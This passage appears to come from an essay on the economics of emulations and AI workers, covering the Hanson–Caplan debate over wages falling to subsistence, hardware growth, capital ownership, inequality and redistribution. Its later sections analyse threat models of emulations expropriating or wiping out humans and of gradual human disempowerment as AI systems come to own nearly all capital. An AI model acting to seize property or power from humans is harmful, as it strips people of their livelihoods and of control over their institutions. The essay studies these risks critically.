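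I expect copies would do well where research means testing a long list of possibilities, and badly where everyone is stuck and someone needs to see the problem differently. Hanson's forecast that 1,000 clans would do most of the work makes this weakness more serious, because such an economy could have trillions of researchers but only about a thousand kinds of mind. Nobody has been able to copy a mind, so nobody has measured how quickly the ideas of identical minds diverge.

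Digital workers' similarity to one another would probably limit new ideas more than their poverty would. Kremer considers the possibility that poor people invent less. Assuming land's share of output is a third, he finds that a larger population would slow progress only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. A digital worker's subsistence wage also covers whatever it needs to work well.

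Somebody also has to pay the researchers. In Jones's simulation of history, people in the twentieth century produced about 110,000 times as many new ideas per year as people in 25,000 BC. He breaks this increase into three factors:

- Population growth multiplied the number of ideas by 108.
- Earlier discoveries, which made later ones easier, multiplied it by 4.
- A larger share of output going to inventors multiplied it by 245.

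The last factor is mostly what was left over after Jones fitted the model to population data, so it isn't a direct measurement of property rights. But weak property rights would also be a problem for emulations. If rivals can use a discovery for free, a clan that pays for research has an expense they don't. Fierce competition could then leave it with no profit to spend on research, so an economy with many minds might have few researchers.

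Jones notes that machines could replace people in producing ideas, and that growth could then speed up. Machines that do research add ideas without adding to the number of people who share human income. But they still compete with humans for land and energy, and their ideas may also make it cheaper to replace human workers. Humans could gain a lot from such research, but perhaps not through their wages.

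### Learning by doing

Technology can also improve without researchers, because people get better at making things the more they make. In a variant of Hanson's growth model, general technology rises with the total amount the economy has ever produced, and computer prices fall as experience with computers accumulates. In the version that matches recent growth, each doubling of total experience raises general technology by about 17 per cent and cuts computer prices by about 46 per cent.

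This makes growth extremely sensitive to automation. If machines take over a small part of human work, lowering labour's exponent in the production formula from 0.25 to 0.241, output doubles every 13 months instead of every 16 years. If technology improved at a fixed pace, the same change would shorten the doubling time only to 14 years. At an exponent of 0.24, steady growth becomes impossible and the economy keeps accelerating.

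The variant's predictions change too much when a parameter moves by 0.01 to be of much use as a forecast. Hanson keeps his main model simpler because he wants conservative results. But the variant shows that very fast learning need not raise the pay of digital workers. With his numbers, computer prices fall about eight times as fast as output grows. If output doubled every 13 months, the price of a computer would halve roughly every seven weeks, and a machine worker's pay would fall with it.

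Learning by doing, like research, raises income per head only if its gains exceed the losses from crowding. If the number of workers and total output both double, general technology rises by 17 per cent. If b is 0.2, crowding alone would cut income per head by 13 per cent, so the net effect is a rise of about 2 per cent. If b is 0.4, crowding alone would cut it by 24 per cent, and the net effect is a fall of 11 per cent. Income per head rises only if b is below 0.23, a threshold not far below the estimate of a third for research.

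### Physical limits to growth

All these models assume that there are always more ideas to find. Kremer warns that his model has no ultimate limit on technology and no exhaustible resources, and that population growth could lower long-run income in a model that included them. When A stops rising in the formula, each new worker makes the average worker poorer through crowding. In 1994 Hanson expected even ordinary humans to get richer only until raw materials or new knowledge started to run out.

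People disagree about whether ideas must run out. A good novel can be worth more than a telephone directory without using more atoms, so perhaps people will always find ways to get more value from the same atoms. Hanson once wrote that he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom. He later came to think that physics as we understand it does imply limits, though he concedes that he can't prove future physics will imply them too. His later view seems reasonable to me. An unlimited supply of value is possible, but it would be a strange main forecast.

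Limits also matter sooner in a fast-growing economy. In Barnett's example, growth by a factor of 10^129 took 30,000 years at 1 per cent a year. If output doubled every 18 months, as in Hanson's main case, the same growth would take about 640 years. At that pace, even if ideas lifted emulations' incomes above subsistence, they could keep incomes there for only a few centuries. After that, incomes would stay high only if the population stopped growing.

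## How fast wages would fall to subsistence

We can know where wages would settle without knowing how long they would take to get there. In England before industrialisation, wages took at least a century to fall halfway back after a plague raised them. The growth model Hanson uses has no such delay, because he assumes that investors can produce and use any kind of capital instantly.

Without that assumption, somebody has to build chip plants, power stations and data centres before the workers can run. The workers also have to learn their jobs, and firms have to find useful work for them. Wages can fall only as fast as the slowest of these steps allows.

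### Counting the doublings

Suppose an employer pays $50,000 a year for a worker that costs $1,000 a year to run, as in the earlier example of scarce computers. The gross wage would have to fall fiftyfold to reach the running cost. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published estimate.

If labour's share of output is 0.6 and all other inputs are fixed, output is proportional to L^0.6, where L is the total amount of human and digital labour. The wage is then proportional to L^(−0.4), so each doubling of labour lowers it by about 24 per cent. For the wage to fall fiftyfold, labour has to multiply by

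50^(1/0.4) = 50^2.5 ≈ 17,700

This is about 14 doublings. It takes 14 years if labour doubles once a year, and 14 months if it doubles once a month.

Other inputs would probably not stay fixed. More factories and tools would raise the value of each worker, which would delay the fall in wages. Cheaper hardware would lower the cost of running each worker, so wages would have further to fall.

| Labour doubles every | Other inputs | Running cost | Time until the wage reaches running cost | Wage at that point |
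|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | Fixed | Fixed | 14 years | $1,000 |
| Year | Double every two years | Fixed | 28 years | $1,000 |
| Year | Fixed | Halves every two years | Never | – |
| Month | Fixed | Fixed | 14 months | $1,000 |
| Month | Double every two years | Fixed | 15 months | $1,000 |
| Month | Fixed | Halves every two years | 16 months | $630 |

In the third row, the wage still falls fiftyfold in 14 years, but by then a worker costs only about $8 a year to run. The wage keeps falling but never drops to the running cost. Such a large gap would normally attract more investment, so this case can last only if something physical prevents people from building hardware faster. Most of the gap would go to whoever owns the hardware. A human competing for the same job would be as badly off as in the first row.

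The number of doublings depends heavily on labour's share. Hanson uses an exponent of 0.25, which leaves out education because he counts it as capital. With that exponent, labour would have to multiply only 184-fold, which takes seven or eight doublings.

The timing also depends on how many digital workers there are at the start. If there is one for every thousand humans, the digital workforce has to double ten times to match the human one, and wages fall by only about a quarter as it does. Wages then take another 14 doublings to reach running cost, or 24 in total. If the digital workforce doubled every month, wages would fall by a quarter in the first ten months and by 97 per cent of what remained in the next 14.

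### Hanson's monthly doubling

Hanson estimates that the emulation economy would double about once a month. He gives two reasons in his summary of the debate with Caplan. Standard growth models predict much faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers. Growth rates have also jumped by more than a factor of fifty twice before, when farming replaced foraging and when industry replaced farming. Each jump took less time than the economy had previously taken to double.

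Caplan calls this Hanson's "single craziest claim". He thinks hundreds of bottlenecks would slow such growth, and that zoning alone could be enough. Even the most favourable political environments have plenty of regulation, and he expects shortages of natural resources and good locations. According to Hanson, Caplan would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world economy's growth rate.

Hanson replies that one could have made the same argument against farming and industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He expects regulation to delay the emulation economy too, and says his book is mainly about what happens afterwards. He also asks whether the obstacles would last if removing them could quickly let one city or nation dominate the world.

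In his reply to Hanson on *The Age of Em*, Caplan argues that bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles, so monthly doubling of the economy would require overcoming bottlenecks at an accelerating rate. He gives emulations about a 1 per cent chance of arriving within a century and, if they do arrive, considers one in a million a generous estimate of the chance of monthly doubling. He predicts that at least 95 per cent of empirical growth economists would agree, though he cites no survey.

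The past jumps are better evidence for a large increase in growth than for a doubling time of one month. In Hanson's model, the economy doubles every 16 years before machine workers arrive. A fiftyfold jump would shorten this to about four months, while monthly doubling would require a jump of about 190-fold. With machine workers, Hanson's main model gives a doubling time of 18 months, which falls to less than six months if he makes capital and labour a fifth more important in production. The last two figures assume that machines take no time to build.

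Past growth was also slow enough for people to deal with obstacles as they arose. By Kremer's figures, world population took almost 2,000 years to double in the first millennia of farming. A rule that took ten years to change would hardly have mattered then, but in an economy that doubles every month, it would last for 120 doublings.

Hanson's point about competition between places answers the zoning objection well. If a city produced a thousandth of the world's output and doubled every month while output elsewhere stayed constant, it would match the rest of the world in ten months. Strict rules elsewhere would then make little difference, unless other countries refused to sell the city what it needed. Competition does much less to overcome a shortage of raw materials or the delay when a machine takes a year to build.

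The dispute over wages is more about timing than direction. In the first row of the table, output grows about 350-fold while the wage falls fiftyfold. That growth would take 68 years if emulations only doubled the growth rate from 4.3 to 8.6 per cent a year, but less than nine months if the economy doubled every month. Caplan's bottlenecks could therefore keep gross wages above running cost for several human generations, but they are no reason to expect wages to stay above it forever.

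### How fast people are building hardware

Nobody can build an emulation, but companies are building large amounts of hardware for AI. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. At the current rate, 14 doublings would take between ten and eleven years.

The capacity to run AI agents, meaning AI models that carry out tasks over many steps, has grown faster than computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agents keep long records of their work in memory, so they benefit from chips with more and faster memory as well as more computing power. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, 14 doublings would take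 a little over six years.

That pace probably won't last. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the estimate, attributes much of the increase to one unusually good generation of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 can run eight times as many agents as the older H200, but that its successor will improve on the GB300 only 2.2-fold. These estimates also assume good conditions. In a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted output.

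In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, identifies processors, memory and power as the main bottlenecks. He expects ASML, which makes equipment for chip plants, to be the main constraint by 2030. He doesn't expect power to be a problem in the United States.

One company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Epoch AI assumes that 16 weeks pass between TSMC's production of the silicon wafers and their use in AI chips. If the economy doubled every month, demand for processors would grow about thirteenfold in that time. Chip makers would have to build far ahead of demand or find a much faster process.

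Memory is already scarce. It accounts for 63 per cent of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) expects sales of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, to quadruple to $619 billion in 2026 and prices to keep rising through 2027. Micron, a large memory manufacturer, predicts that shortages will get worse in 2027 and again in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*.

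Estimates of power use are less precise. The AI chips sold by January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the total in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's use.

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip. Starting from 10 gigawatts, five doublings would therefore cost nearly $12 trillion at current prices and efficiency. If capacity doubled monthly, all of that investment would be needed within five months.

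AI hardware can currently grow much faster than the economy because it is still a small part of the economy. In the United States, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking had doubled from 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of GDP by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Six more doublings would bring it to 90 per cent. Long before then, further growth would have to come from cheaper hardware, more efficient models or a faster-growing economy. Digital workers might provide all of these, especially if they can build chip plants and power stations, but Hanson and Caplan disagree about this feedback.

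### Learning jobs and finding work

Hardware is useful only if the workers running on it know what to do. If each newcomer needs an experienced colleague's help for three months, the workforce can't double more than once every three months, however many computers are available.

Copying experienced workers weakens this limit, but a copy still has to learn the specifics of a new firm or client. An emulation running 260 times faster than a human brain, Hanson's estimate for molecular-scale computers, could complete a three-month apprenticeship in just over eight hours, but only if its teacher ran equally fast. If it had to learn from human clients or by operating heavy machinery, it would spend most of its time waiting.

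Firms also have to reorganise their work. A law firm with 100 lawyers that added 1.7 million more would have to find clients for them, divide the cases and check that the results fitted together. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Trammell similarly argues that even millions of virtual researchers might make limited progress, because someone has to divide, coordinate and recombine their work. Until firms solve such problems, extra workers add little, so employers would pay less for another one. Slow absorption can therefore reduce wages as well as delay investment.

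The available evidence shows that AI uptake varies widely. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* includes an October 2026 estimate that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, was doubling about once a month. These researchers build such systems and work mostly on computers. Tom's Hardware reports that in a McKinsey survey, the share of large organisations expanding their use of agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year. Use can therefore double monthly inside one exceptional firm, at least for a while, but that is a poor guide to how quickly the whole economy could absorb digital workers.

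### Why AI agents are not a count of workers

Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026) estimates how many agents could run on the AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027. They calculate the number of chips from forecasts of high-bandwidth memory, the scarce component, and multiply it by the number of agents each chip can run. The full report gives 33 to 171 million agents running on the most capable current models.

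An agent can work 168 hours a week, so Li and Bye count it as about four full-time employees. The agents would therefore be equivalent to 140 to 700 million full-time workers, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, and they would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

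An agent in this estimate is one continuously running session of a model. Li and Bye count hours and note that the quality of the work varies. A session might write good code for an hour but be unable to manage a project, deal with a client or detect its own mistakes. Such a session replaces some of a programmer's tasks and may make the programmer more valuable. The more than tenfold difference between the two types of model also calls for caution, because moving to a cheaper model creates far more agents but not necessarily more useful labour.

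The estimate is also based on all the chips running agents all the time. Companies need some of the chips for training and research, and data centres may not be ready when the chips arrive. When Li and Bye estimate revenue, they assume that only 20 per cent of the computing power serves paying customers. On that assumption, the paid work would equal the hours of 28 to 140 million full-time workers.

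Even if every agent were a perfect substitute, these numbers would be too small to cut wages fiftyfold. Adding 700 million workers to 100 million doubles the workforce three times, which would lower the wage by about 56 per cent with the exponent used earlier. Adding 8 billion would lower it by about 83 per cent, which would still be a disaster for anyone who lived on those wages. Both figures assume that all the agents compete with American knowledge workers and that no other input grows, so they are closer to an upper bound than a forecast.

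### Falling prices and scarce chips

The price of AI work of a given quality is falling much faster than hardware prices. *The plunging price of thought*, a September 2026 report for Epoch AI by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023. That is thirteenfold a year, faster than the price of electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which covers tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, finds a five- to tenfold fall each year.

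Part of this comes from better hardware and part from more efficient models, and *The Price of Progress* also mentions economic forces such as competition. More efficient models let existing chips run more workers. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and better models tripled the number of equally capable workers per unit of computing power each year, the digital workforce would grow 7.5-fold a year and double 14 times in about five years. The calculation applies to wages only once models are good enough to replace workers. *The Price of Progress* finds that much of the recent improvement on difficult tests came from models that cost more to run, so the best AI workers may not get cheaper nearly as fast.

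Emulations might benefit less from better software because they have to reproduce a particular brain, so hardware prices are a safer guide to their cost. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016. The cost of a given amount of computing therefore halved about every 21 months over roughly nine years, close to the two years Hanson assumed.

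Falling costs don't guarantee falling wages if demand grows faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year. Demand at current prices appears to be growing about tenfold a year, although the evidence is indirect and Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. It expects a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models while ordinary users switch to smaller ones.

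There is already some sign of this. Patel argues that an H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, is worth more than it was three years ago. An old chip can gain value even as AI work gets cheaper, because better AI models let it do more work per hour and there are too few new chips to meet demand. In Hanson's model, by contrast, computers only lose value.

Li and Bye think the supply of computing power could exceed demand at current prices by the end of 2027. If 20 per cent of computing power serves paying customers, as they assume, selling that share's output at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading AI companies would earn only about $1 trillion even if their revenue kept growing fivefold a year. Unless demand grows faster than that, companies will have to cut prices or leave chips idle.

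## Capital owners and retired humans

An economy of digital workers could become very rich while the workers earned only their upkeep. The rest of the output would go to people who own things the workers need, such as computers and land, to holders of the loans that paid for the workers' copying and, if the law allows it, to owners of the workers themselves. Returns on these assets would differ widely, and some would be high for only a few years.

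### Who gets the rest of the output

Even when billions of workers need computers, most of the rent a computer earns only makes up for its falling price. At the rates in the earlier example from Hanson's growth model, a computer that rents for $1,000 a year gives its owner only $125 of income, ignoring electricity. The large profits come earlier, while computers are scarce, and go to whoever owned chips or chip factories before everyone else could build more.

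Land is different, because nobody can make more of it and its rent rises as workers multiply. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel estimate that about 5 per cent of world income now goes to land and other natural resources. They expect this share to approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, but think it may stay low for a long time.

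In his 1994 essay, Hanson suggests that humans could also profit from lending to copies. If most people owned a typical mix of assets that included shares in the lending firms, and repayments took a large enough part of the copies' wages, most people would get richer even as their own wages fell. A copied lawyer who earns $50,000 and costs $1,000 to run can put most of her wage toward repayment. How much she pays depends on whether lenders or willing lawyers are scarcer. The lender has to collect quickly, because once copies fill the profession and the wage drops to $1,300, she has almost nothing left to repay with.

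The owner of a mind earns its wage minus its costs. Caplan expects humans to own emulations, which would leave humans with all the wealth. But in a crowded trade an emulation would be worth little to its owner, since at most $100 of the lawyer's $1,300 would be left after hardware and training. A mind is valuable property only while it can do something its rivals can't. Similarly, the developer of an AI model can charge well above running cost only until competitors catch up.

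### What Hanson and Caplan agreed on

In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan reports that he and Hanson, despite their disagreements, once concluded in conversation that wages would fall to subsistence for humans and machines alike. They expected humans to consume far more than subsistence anyway, because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. The robots would have to live on their wages. Caplan summed this up as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who argued that growing populations make people richer.

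ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* replied that this means plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, as Karl Marx predicted. According to the reply, Marx's forecast has not come true in the roughly 150 years since he made it, but it is plausible for the future, and the remedy is the one Marx recommended, socialism. The reply argues that people should be able to share the surplus peacefully if the robots are mere machines, but predicts a slave revolt if they are sentient.

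The reply describes the economics better than the slogan does. Malthus's account would fit a human who owns nothing, while Simon's would fit an emulated lawyer who bought land early. Humans and owners are the same group only at the start, because humans own everything before the first emulation exists. The slogan stays true only if humans keep their property and enough of them own some.

### Humans as retirees

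Hanson compares humans in an emulation economy to retirees. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Hanson points out that societies today don't kill their retirees and take their savings. He argues that doing so would threaten the legal, financial and political systems everyone else relies on, and that working people have many personal ties to retirees. He calls it "a reasonable hope" that emulations would treat humans the same way, provided that they use the same or closely connected institutions and keep many ties to humans.

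Emulations would also retire. In *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson expects a typical emulation to run about 1,000 times as fast as a human. Unless it was a short-lived copy, it would work usefully for perhaps a century of its own time, then retire to a slower speed. A working emulation that wanted a secure retirement would therefore have some reason to defend retirees' savings.

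In his 1994 essay, Hanson also considers whether emulations might revolt against humans. He notes that short people could in principle kill all the tall people, but don't, partly because the killing might then spread to other groups, such as blond people, and partly because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common, he argues, between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their masters. He therefore recommends letting emulations live, work, lend and trade among ordinary people, and warns against banishing them to space or the sea, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property.

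*Prefer Law To Values* extends the comparison to robots in general. Someone choosing a country to retire in has few skills to offer, so they should care most that the locals obey the law and respect property, and much less that the locals share their tastes. On this view, humans don't need to give robots human values, as long as robots settle disputes by a law that both sides accept.

The argument about shared institutions is stronger than the one about friendship. An emulation running 1,000 times as fast as a human would experience a ten-minute phone call as about a week. It could slow down for the call, but then its colleagues would be a week older when it returned. Hanson himself describes humans as mostly outsiders to the emulation economy, who can watch recordings of its fast events but not take part in them. Personal ties between humans and emulations would therefore be hard to maintain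 beyond the first few years of emulation time.

### A smaller share of much greater wealth

In a passage from his book that Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Predictions*, Hanson writes that the total wealth of humans grows rapidly but eventually becomes a small fraction of all wealth. Humans are less able than emulations, so they choose worse investments, and they are more impatient, so they spend more of what their investments earn.

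Suppose humans own everything at first. Their wealth then grows by 40 per cent a year, while total wealth grows by 45 per cent, the growth rate of output in Hanson's main model. Both rates are continuously compounded. The human share after t years is e^(0.40t) ÷ e^(0.45t), or e^(−0.05t).

| Years | Human wealth (start = 1) | Total wealth (start = 1) | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 90 | 61% |
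| 20 | 2,981 | 8,103 | 37% |
| 50 | 485 million | 5.9 billion | 8% |

After 20 years, humans are nearly 3,000 times richer and own 37 per cent of the world's wealth. Their share hardly affects how much they can buy of anything that factories can make more of, because that depends on how much richer they are. The share matters more for beachfront land. If the price of land rises in proportion to total wealth, a person who started with savings but no land could buy only 37 per cent as much of it as before. Someone who already owned the land could keep it.

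A gap of five percentage points could arise if everyone earned 45 per cent but humans spent a twentieth of their wealth each year while emulations reinvested everything. A faster economy wouldn't then make the human share fall any faster, because the gap would stay at five points. The gap could also arise if humans invested badly and earned returns a ninth lower than average. If the economy doubled every month, that would bring their share down to 37 per cent in about 13 months. In a fast economy, bad investments would therefore reduce the human share much more than moderate spending would.

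Humans could perhaps avoid bad investments by paying for good advice. Trammell and Patel assume that AI advisers eventually make all investment decisions, so individual talent stops mattering. Patience would still matter, because in their account the world ends up belonging to those who start out richest, save the most, take the amount of risk that gives the best long-run growth, and prevent their heirs from squandering the fortune. Some humans could meet these conditions, for instance through trusts that forbid large withdrawals, but their heirs would then have to spend little relative to their wealth.

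Hanson told readers in 1994 that those who didn't want to be copied should get used to "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage". Caplan objects to the word "marginalized". He argues that if subsistence farmers owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's assets, nobody would call them marginalized, even if they never ran a company. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he chose the word to acknowledge his audiences' worries. People complain about no longer being at the centre of events, he says, even when they understand that humans could own most of the new world for a while. Caplan's example fits the early years well, but in the calculation above humans hold less than half of all wealth after 14 years. As minority owners, they could be very rich without being in charge.

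### How long the peace might last

Caplan's more serious objection is that a peace lasting many generations of emulations might be very short for the humans who depend on it. Hanson says that emulations experience millennia in one human year. Caplan supposes that each generation of emulations has a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, and calculates a risk of around 40 per cent per human year. In his reply to Hanson on *The Age of Em*, he concludes that emulations would probably wipe humans out about a year into the era.

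Caplan's 40 per cent yearly risk of expropriation requires about 100 generations a year. If emulations run 1,000 times as fast as humans and a generation is 25 years of their time, a year contains 40 generations and the risk is 18 per cent. If a generation is a century-long career, a year contains ten and the risk is 5 per cent. The 0.5 per cent risk per generation is Caplan's illustrative figure, and one ten times smaller would cut each result to about a tenth. The calculation therefore doesn't establish how likely expropriation is, but it does show that a promise has to be extremely reliable to last thousands of years, even if those years fit into a few of ours.

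The risk might shrink over time, since a rule that has survived 50 generations may be harder to break than a new one, but Caplan expects it to grow. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he predicts that within a few generations emulations would have a separate identity and social life, which are the usual preconditions for ethnic conflict. The emulations would also vastly outnumber a group that owned most of the wealth and contributed nothing.

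Hanson replies that he was offering less reassurance than Caplan thought. He says that a reasonable hope is quite different from "don't worry", and that even if humans survive the year or two of the emulation era, he can say little about what comes next. This fairly describes what he wrote, but as Caplan pointed out, it doesn't answer Caplan's arithmetic. Someone who doubts that emulations would run so fast has a better answer, because at human speed a 0.5 per cent risk per generation would amount to about 2 per cent in a century.

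Caplan doesn't expect this disaster, because he thinks emulations would be docile. But he argues that Hanson's more human-like emulations would do a poor job of protecting other people's pensions.

### People who own nothing

A comfortable retirement requires income other than wages. Hanson writes in the book that individual humans without assets, the ability to steal, private charity or government support "are likely to starve", and Caplan agrees with him on this point.

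Fast growth would reduce the savings a person needs. Suppose food and housing cost $10,000 a year. At a return of 5 per cent, someone needs $200,000 to live on the income. At 45 per cent, about $22,000 is enough, and anything above that grows rapidly. But someone with $5,000 would earn too little to live on and run out of money in about seven months. A modest difference in savings could therefore decide whether a family became rich or destitute. If the price of food rose as workers competed for land and energy, people would need more savings.

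Many people own little or no capital. According to Trammell and Patel, about 25 per cent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and about 42 per cent held no stocks as of 2022. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, usually their own homes. An ordinary house would gain little value from automation, because it doesn't help produce computers or energy and the very rich would have no use for it.

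Hanson has long advised people to prepare by spreading their assets, saving more and, if possible, selling part of their future wages in exchange for shares. In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, he proposes a more precise arrangement. An insurer defines an event, for example that the share of people in work or looking for it falls from over 35 per cent to under 10 per cent in less than ten years. It then splits a share in a global index fund into two claims, one that pays out the share if the event happens by a given date and one that pays out if it doesn't. If the share costs $100 and investors think the event has a one in ten chance, a worker might pay about $10 for the first claim and an investor who doubts the forecast about $90 for the second. The insurer can't go bankrupt on the deal, because it already holds the share.

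Diversifying would protect only people who can spare the money and who take the danger seriously in time. Hanson wrote in 1994 that people might choose not to diversify and later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) assume that private insurance won't be enough, because people have very limited access to long-term cover against losing the value of their work. They call labour economically redundant when the machines that replace it cost less than human subsistence. Income then has to come from widely shared capital or from public benefits. They favour an unconditional basic income over benefits that require people to work. Targeting benefits at the needy saves money only while most people aren't needy, and once labour is redundant, the vast majority would be.

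They also ask who should stop working first. A planner who wants the greatest total well-being would start with the people who produce least and enjoy their jobs least, since they lose little by stopping. Current welfare systems often push these people into work. Anyone who values a job for its structure or companionship could keep it, even if the market wage fell to zero.

Redistribution might do less damage than it does today. Hanson argues that taxing retired humans to support other retired humans can't discourage them from working. Caplan objected that taxing emulations would discourage emulations, but Hanson says his claim was about humans. Hanson's argument holds for work but not for saving. Trammell and Patel expect a tax on capital to do more harm than it does now, because growth in an automated economy depends on how much people save.

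Taxing emulations would also raise a question of fairness. In 1994 Hanson preferred taxing copies to forbidding them, with the proceeds going to those who would otherwise lose out. He acknowledged in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would be "a tax on the poor, paid to the relatively rich". The copies would earn barely more than their upkeep, while many of the humans who received the money would own property. This is a serious objection if emulations can suffer from poverty, but it doesn't apply to an AI system that has no needs of its own.

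### Whether the wealth would spread

The most optimistic account is *Life after work*, and Barnett and colleagues have a commercial interest in its conclusions. The essay appears on the website of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible, and it ends by advertising jobs for software engineers.

They compare humanity to the citizens of Qatar. Migrants make up about 94 per cent of Qatar's workforce, but only citizens can claim most welfare benefits, including pensions of at least $5,700 a month and retirement from the age of 50. With trillions of digital workers, they argue, all of humanity could live like this. If American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They expect governments to do something similar, because public social spending in developed countries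 has risen from single-digit percentages of national output a century ago to between 15 and 35 per cent. They take the failure of the rich to stop this rise as evidence that wealth gives people less political power than is commonly thought.

The arithmetic is plausible if output grows that much, but the comparison with Qatar assumes the most important condition, that humans would hold power over trillions of digital workers. Qatari citizens hold power over migrant workers because they control the state, so the example shows only that a small group can live well from other people's work while it holds power. Welfare spending is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it grew while governments and employers needed workers. Barnett and colleagues reassure only citizens of rich democracies, and concede that people elsewhere with negligible capital might live dreary lives or even starve.

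Trammell and Patel expect much greater inequality unless governments prevent it. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because accumulating more machines lowered the return on each one and raised wages, so the process corrected itself. Once machines no longer need workers, this correction disappears.

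The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, if everyone has the same, to 1, if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. When nearly all income comes from capital, the distribution of income resembles that of capital. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Many of the fastest-growing companies are also closed to small investors, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 to 19 per cent since 2000.

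Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been combining imported equipment with cheap labour. If pensioners in Norway were rich and farmers in Malawi were destitute, the slogan about people and robots would be true only on average.

Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. Korinek and Juelfs suggest taxing land, which can't move abroad or shrink, but Trammell and Patel reply in effect that such a tax can't raise more than the roughly 5 per cent of income that natural resources earn. Capital is a larger tax base, but it can move abroad. If capital doubles every year and an investor sends all new investment to a country with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as its rival within a year.

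In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht objects that this argument conflates several separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, how much returns differ between investors and who really pays a tax. Concentration would be slower if returns differed little, but it would still be a problem for people who started with no capital on which to earn a return.

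### Property without power

All these plans depend on courts and governments that continue to protect people who produce nothing. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that such protection has lasted largely because institutions needed people. States needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even autocrats had a reason to educate their subjects and keep them reasonably content. Companies needed customers, who had money because they worked. In the United States, wages make up about 60 per cent of national output and consumer spending about 70 per cent.

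If AI does the work, a state can fund itself with taxes on AI companies and has less to lose by ignoring its citizens. This can happen without anyone planning it, because firms that replace people outcompete those that don't, and then use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. Human voters could in principle stop the process, but their influence declines as it goes on.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, humans are prosperous but control a shrinking part of the economy, much as in Hanson's forecast. In the absolute case, they can't meet basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because companies stop maintaining supply chains that serve only humans. People who own land would be partly protected from being outbid, since they would collect the higher rents, but only while the state enforced their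 title, and governments have seized property before. Kulveit and colleagues argue that past regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they relied on people, and that this limit might disappear.

A 2026 critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while humans gradually lose influence. If mass poverty or unrest interrupted that progress, people might regain some leverage before losing it for good. The interruption might slow their loss of influence, but it would help only if they used the time to change the institutions.

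Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive without human labour. They argue that power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being necessary for production, and that AI may spread that ability widely by making biological weapons easier to build. One of the *Gradual Disempowerment* group replied in the comments on their essay that such weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. The state would also have a reason to control or reduce a population able to make them. The reply is convincing, and a threat of mass murder would be a terrible way to secure retired people's incomes in any case. The same commenter expects AI systems to end up owning nearly all capital, because new kinds of assets would appear too quickly for humans to know what to buy.

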